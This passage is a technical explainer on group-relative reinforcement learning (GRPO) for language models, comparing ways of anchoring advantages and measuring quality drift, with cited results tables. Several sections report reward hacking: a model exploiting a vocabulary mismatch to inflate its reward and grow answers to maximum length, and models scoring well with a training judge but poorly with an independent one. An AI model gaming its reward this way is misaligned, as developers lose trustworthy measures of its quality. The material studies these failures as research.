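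These agents learned with PPO and a related method instead of GRPO, and their reward compared each agent with its own past instead of with parallel attempts. The choice of comparison matters for drift because if eight attempts all go backward, a ranking still puts one of them first, but comparing each attempt with its own earlier state gives all eight a negative reward.

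## What happens when training is given a fixed standard

An anchor is a reference point from outside the sampled group. It can allow training to distinguish a group of poor answers from a group of good ones, much as adding a few rating items to a forced-choice questionnaire restores information about absolute levels. Researchers have tried several kinds of anchor, which differ in what they hold fixed and in how they treat a group of eight equally bad answers.

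| Anchor | What it holds fixed | Advantages of eight equally bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A minimum acceptable reward | Negative |
| Added scores | Imaginary rewards in unanimous groups | Negative in some versions, zero in others |
| Running average | Nothing for good, since it follows the model's own results | Zero |
| Second judge | Another way of scoring the same answer | Zero |
| Frozen model | The order in which an earlier model ranked the answers | Zero, with a separate penalty for changing that order |

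### A threshold that failed answers can't pass

Garg and colleagues, who objected that GRPO can reinforce failed answers, trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to coding and math problems. The model saw one correct and one wrong solution and rated each of them −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depended on the rating of the correct solution minus the rating of the wrong one:

| Difference in ratings | Raw reward |
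|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 |
| −4 or −3 | −2 |

A reward below zero means that the model failed to prefer the correct solution. In one example, it rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was lower, at −1.125 (as it would be if seven answers earned −1 and one earned −2), so the failed answer got an advantage of +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages.

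CoRPO, the remedy, changes the baseline to

b = max(threshold, group mean)

and subtracts b from each raw reward. With a threshold of 0, the answer in the example gets an advantage of −1. As long as a group's mean is below the threshold, the baseline stays fixed and the advantages show how far the group falls short. Above the threshold, CoRPO is the same as mean-centered GRPO, so a decline in the group mean from 0.9 to 0.1 still cancels out. The threshold set the baseline for about 70% of the samples early in training and about 20% later.

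The table gives the results on 196 coding tasks and 157 math tasks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, GRPO | Solved at least once in 16 attempts, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Coding | Math | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Math | Math | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
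| Math | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did worse than GRPO on the kind of problem used in training and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues conclude that CoRPO produces more general reasoning, but the differences are small. In the last two columns, each difference amounts to one or two test problems.

### Does the threshold explain the result?

A constant baseline cancels out of the average update, so giving every failure a negative advantage can't by itself change what the model learns on average. CoRPO's baseline is not quite constant, because it rises with the group mean when high rewards push that mean above the threshold. But raising one answer's reward by 1 raises the baseline by at most 1/G, where G is the group size. In groups of eight, the average CoRPO update therefore scales every reward difference by a factor between 7/8 and 1, while mean-centered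 GRPO always scales it by 7/8.

The gains must have another source, possibly filtering. Garg and colleagues discarded every group whose responses all received the same reward. This removes no training signal from GRPO, but in CoRPO a group of eight equal failures would have had eight negative advantages.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds 5% of the time. Let ∇p be the gradient of the success rate. Without filtering, CoRPO's average update would be about 2·∇p. Discarding the groups in which all eight attempts fail removes 0.95⁷·∇p, or 0.70·∇p, and leaves 1.30·∇p. Mean-centered GRPO gives 1.75·∇p, so CoRPO's steps are about a quarter shorter on hard prompts. At a success rate of 50%, the filter removes less than 0.01·∇p.

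The training curves fit this account. Midway through training on coding, CoRPO had solved 75.6% of the hard coding problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, CoRPO had risen to 80.9% and GRPO had fallen to 81.7%. This measure is a fixed scale, so GRPO did decline, though only by about seven problems. GRPO's accuracy on the training set stayed above CoRPO's throughout.

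Noise may also play a part. Garg and colleagues point out that the mean of a small group falls below the model's true expected reward about half the time, which makes every advantage in the group too high. The mean is too high about as often, so these errors cancel on average. CoRPO removes some of the overestimates of advantage and makes some of the underestimates larger. Garg and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile because overestimates make the model settle too early on answers it already favors.

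The program made a single update per batch and used no KL penalty, so neither answers from an outdated model nor a KL penalty can be the cause. Other settings mattered more than the baseline. Switching off weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters, raised the share of coding problems that CoRPO solved at least once from 83% to 89% at step 200.

### Imaginary rewards in unanimous groups

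Another way to bring in a standard is to add scores that no answer earned. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do this when the share of unanimous groups in a batch is high. They add K virtual rewards to each unanimous group, which affect only its mean and standard deviation. For k = 1, …, K, the virtual rewards are

- 1 − k/(K + 1) if all the real answers are correct
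- 0.1 · (K − k + 1)/K if all the real answers are wrong

When every answer in a group is correct, the virtual rewards are all below 1, so the real answers get positive advantages. When every answer is wrong, the virtual rewards are all above 0, so the real answers get negative advantages. K rises with the share of unanimous groups, up to G.

This restores the sign of the outcome but little else. With a single virtual reward, each real answer gets an advantage of ±1/√G, or about ±0.35 in groups of eight. The distance to the virtual reward makes no difference because standardization cancels it, so replacing the 0.1 in the second formula with 0.5 would have practically no effect.

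He and colleagues trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 math problems of medium difficulty. By their measure, 28% to 45% of groups were unanimous under GRPO. Their method raised accuracy on math tests by 4 to 6 percentage points. They acknowledge that virtual rewards bias the update but argue that a biased update is better than none.

When rewards only mark answers right or wrong, however, virtual rewards have the same limit as the fixed +1 and −1 that Le and colleagues tried in unanimous groups. On average, both change only the size of a prompt's update, and so how much each prompt counts. The same is true of any method that computes advantages from the rewards alone and makes them positive for correct answers and negative for wrong ones.

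When a model always solves a problem, ∇p is zero. Positive advantages for all its answers then have no effect on average, though each update still pushes the model toward whatever it happened to write. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, came close to this situation by training only on math problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. One of their methods adds k zeros to the rewards of an all-correct group. These are the average scores of a four-billion-parameter model on eight tests of math, reasoning and instruction following:

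| Zeros added | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.4 |

Larger advantages did not lead to better results. With two or eight zeros, the model scored below the 35.8 it had before training. Ordinary GRPO could still improve it because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row can still fail on other attempts. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, benefited from zeros. It scored 28.9 with GRPO, 29.2 with two zeros and 30.7 with three.

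Yang and colleagues got better results by replacing two of the eight answers in an all-correct group with real wrong answers. They tried three ways of making the replacements.

| Wrong answers added | Score, 1.7 billion parameters | Score, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| A correct solution with only its final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| A partial solution that the model continued toward a given wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
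| A wrong solution that the model wrote from scratch when told to | 31.5 | 41.2 |

All three kinds of wrong answer restored the variation in rewards, so the differences in results come from the text of those answers. If a program changes only the final answer of a solution, training penalizes the sound reasoning that came before it. A solution that the model deliberately wrote to be wrong contains mistakes that training can usefully discourage.

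The most successful of these remedies helped by creating a new contrast within the group, and it doesn't restore an absolute level. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so the advantages add up to zero, as in any other group.

### When the standard is the model's own opinion

An added score can also reinforce mistakes if the rewards don't measure correctness. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a model while it was taking a multiple-choice test about unusual events in videos, with no answer key. The model answered each question three times, and the reward for an answer was its share of the votes, weighted by the model's confidence.

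If all three answers agreed, the program added a virtual reward of zero, which gave each answer an advantage of +0.58. This made the model more likely to repeat its unanimous answer, whether right or wrong. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues also asked a reworded version of each question and skipped the question unless both versions produced the same majority answer. This check filters out answers that change with the wording, but it misses a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

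Before the rewording check, accuracy rose in all six settings when the virtual zero was added. But in five of them, the gain was a single video, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. In the sixth, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.0%, or ten videos out of 410.

### An anchor that moves with the model

The anchor in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* is a running average of the model's own accuracy. Yang and colleagues designed it to correct the baseline's error in mixed groups, where the baseline averages

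(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

instead of p. For groups of eight, this is 14.9% at a success rate of 5% and 85.1% at a success rate of 95%. The baseline is too high for every mixed group when the success rate is below 1/8, because at least one of the eight answers is correct.

In mixed groups, wrong answers to easy problems get too small a penalty and correct answers to hard problems get too little credit, but the error cancels out when unanimous groups are included.

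The method tracks the model's accuracy C from batch to batch:

new C = (1 − σ) · old C + σ · (share of correct answers in the batch)

Here σ is the standard deviation of C over recent batches, so the average changes slowly when it has been steady. The program then multiplies each advantage by

λ · exp(±|group mean − C|)

where λ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers to problems that are harder than usual for the model, and for wrong answers to problems that are easier than usual. In the other cases it is negative.

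Suppose C, the anchor built from the model's own past, is 0.5 and one of eight answers is correct. With λ = 1, the correct answer's advantage is multiplied by 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69. If the model gets much worse and C falls to 0.1, the same group counts as slightly easier than usual, and the multipliers become 0.98 and 1.03. Because the anchor falls as the model gets worse, it can't serve as a lasting standard. Weighting also has no effect on groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, because their advantages are already zero.

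The method did improve results. For a four-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five math tests rose from 46.5% with GRPO to 48.7%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, it rose from 49.6% to 52.5%. Yang and colleagues also tried fixed values in place of C:

| Reference accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 46.5% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 48.1% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 47.8% |
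| Fixed at 0.6 | 48.0% |
| Running average | 48.7% |

More than half of the gain remained when training used a fixed number, and the exact value made little difference. Because the rewards are right-or-wrong, the method can only change how much each prompt counts on average. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to a mean-centered update, and the average update from mixed groups already points toward higher accuracy. The gain is therefore more likely to come from reweighting the problems than from correcting the direction of training. On MATH500, the gain was concentrated in the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

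### A second opinion on each reward

A threshold depends on accurate rewards, because an answer that the reward function overrates may pass when it should fail. In ordinary GRPO, an overrated answer also raises the group mean, which lowers the advantages of the other answers. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this damage by scoring every answer in two ways. The more an answer's training score exceeds its second score, the less influence the answer has.

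In their medical experiment, the influence of an answer was

w = exp(−2 · max(0, D/0.1 − 1.645))

where D is the training score minus the second score. An answer keeps its full weight if D is at most 0.16. At a difference of 0.2 the weight is 0.49, and at 0.3 it is only 0.07. The final advantage is

Aᵢ = w̄ · (wᵢ/ν) · φᵢ

The factor φᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and measures how far the answer's reward is from a weighted center of the group. Answers with low weights hardly affect that center. Here w̄ is the average weight in the group, and ν is the square root of the average squared weight. Including w̄ reduces the whole group's influence when all its scores are doubtful.

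The four-billion-parameter model answered medical questions in groups of 16. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a list of criteria to produce the training score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged them without the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions and had no part in training.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
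| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the two | 0.294 | 0.232 |
| Criteria credited by the training judge but not by the independent one | 24.6% | 22.0% |

A developer who looked only at the training score would have chosen the GRPO model, which the training judge preferred, but the independent judge preferred the other model. The comparison uses a single checkpoint from each run.

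STAR-GRPO protects training from inflated rewards, but its advantages, like GRPO's, do not reflect absolute quality. The advantages still add up to zero when the program finds the weighted center exactly. If all 16 answers are poor and both judges score them low, the scores agree and the group keeps its full weight, but the best of the poor answers still gets a positive advantage.

In another experiment, the program fed a model's token IDs directly into a reward model that used a different vocabulary. With GRPO, the model learned to exploit this mismatch. Its reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above the 8.9 that a reference answer earned, and its answers grew to the maximum length. With STAR-GRPO, the score of the properly converted text rose from 3.1 to 4.9. But STAR-GRPO used that score as its reward, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of the weighting itself.

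### Preserving what an earlier model knew

The clearest case of a model improving at the top of its range and declining below it comes from product recommendation. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which product a shopper would choose next. They started with a model trained on recorded choices, then trained it further with GRPO. In each step, the model proposed 16 products. The product the shopper had chosen earned a reward of 1, and the others earned small negative rewards. If the chosen product was not among the 16, every reward was zero.

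Online shops often pass hundreds of a model's suggestions to a second system that makes the final selection, so Chen and colleagues evaluated many more than the first few suggestions. In the table, hit@K is the share of cases in which the shopper's chosen product was among the model's top K suggestions. The figures are averages over three runs on Office, a set of 3,459 office products.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After GRPO with an anchor |
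|---|---|---|---|
| hit@10 | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% |
| hit@50 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 26.3% |
| hit@100 | 31.9% | 29.2% | 32.2% |
| hit@500 | 52.8% | 47.7% | 52.1% |

On one dataset, GRPO improved the top ten results but lowered hit@500 by about five points. The other four datasets showed the same pattern, though hit@500 fell by at most 1.5 points. A test limited to the top ten would have shown only the improvement.

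The loss arises because the record contains one choice per shopper. Suppose a printer cartridge often appears among the 16 suggestions when the shopper bought something else. Each time, training makes the cartridge less likely to be suggested. Since the model uses the same parameters for everyone, the cartridge's score also drops for similar shoppers who would have bought it. If it isn't among the 16 suggestions for those shoppers, all the rewards are zero and no update raises its score again.

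Chen and colleagues checked this explanation by removing some of the advantages. Keeping only the positive ones raised hit@500 by 1.2 points on Office, but the improvement at the top disappeared. Keeping only the negative ones lowered hit@500 by 19 to 21 points across two datasets.

The losses come mainly from a reward that treats every unchosen product as wrong, not from within-group standardization. REINFORCE++, which standardizes over the whole batch, lost three to four times as much as GRPO. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs and uses no groups, lost 4.1 points on Office when the rejected product came from the model's own top suggestions.

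The runs already had a KL penalty that tied the model to its starting point. It failed to protect the other products because the program computed it only on the 16 suggestions. The new anchor covers products outside the group. At each step, the program picks 16 of them, mostly similar to the suggestions, and converts the scores from the frozen starting model and the current model into two probability distributions over these 16, q₀ and q. It then adds

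0.1 · KL(q₀ ‖ q)

to the training loss. The penalty is zero as long as the differences between the products' scores stay the same.

The anchor recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on Office, and hit@500 returned to its starting level or slightly above on the other four datasets. The anchor helped most where the loss had been largest. Before training, Chen and colleagues calculated which products GRPO would penalize most. For the Office shoppers who had chosen those products, hit@500 fell by 23.4 points with GRPO and by 3.1 with the anchor, in one run of each.

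The anchor is also a relative measure. Adding the same amount to all 16 scores leaves the penalty unchanged, so it doesn't stop the whole set from becoming more or less likely.

Staying close to an earlier model is also not the same as being good. Suppose the frozen model gives two products probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training reverses them. The divergence is then

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83

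whether the reversal corrected a mistake or created one. The anchor worked here because the starting model's ranking was mostly worth keeping. With a poor starting model, the same penalty would preserve its errors.

### Measuring whether quality has changed

A developer can also keep the update unchanged and measure quality separately. The easiest way is to have the model answer a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals and record the average raw reward. Small changes in this average may be due to chance. With 200 prompts, eight answers to each and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so a fall of less than about 3.5 points is weak evidence of a real decline.

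An average can also hide a large decline on some prompts behind gains on others. In the Office data, shoppers whose choices GRPO tended to reward gained about 3 points of hit@500, while the worst-affected group lost more than 20 points. Raw rewards also don't reveal errors in the reward function, and they are useless if the reward is a win rate within the group.

He and colleagues recommend logging the share of unanimous groups, those whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which adds no overhead. Across 245 runs, this share early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. But the runs differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, all of which can affect both the share and the accuracy. A high share can mean that the model solves everything or nothing, so a developer should record the all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

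A frozen judge not used in training can reveal an inflated reward, as in the medical experiment. Its version and instructions have to stay the same, or its scores from different dates are not comparable. It will miss any fault it shares with the training judge. Tian and colleagues prove that if a trick raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their difference can detect it. For example, if both judges overrate confident answers, the model can become more confident without becoming more accurate, and both scores will rise.

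Comparing new answers with stored ones from an earlier model works even when no judge can give reliable absolute scores. The stored answers don't change, so the model's win rate against them can rise above or fall below one half, while the average win rate within a group is always one half. A high win rate shows only that the new answers tend to be better than the old ones, which may have been bad.

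Inconsistent preferences can also mislead this test. In the earlier example of a judge with circular preferences, the model's average quality fell by a third between the first and second stages, yet the second-stage model would win 58% of comparisons with answers stored at the first stage. The third stage would beat the second by the same margin, and the first would beat the third. A developer who stores answers from several checkpoints can see that the results are circular.

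Finally, a developer can measure outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as the validity of each step in a proof, the variety of the answers, or performance on another kind of task. Chen and colleagues found the loss in recommendations only because they looked far below the top ten. These measures catch only faults that somebody thought to look for. The warning rule from the Dark Room study also depended on signs of one particular failure. Tracking many outcomes also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5% significance level and nothing has changed, on average one will still appear to have changed.
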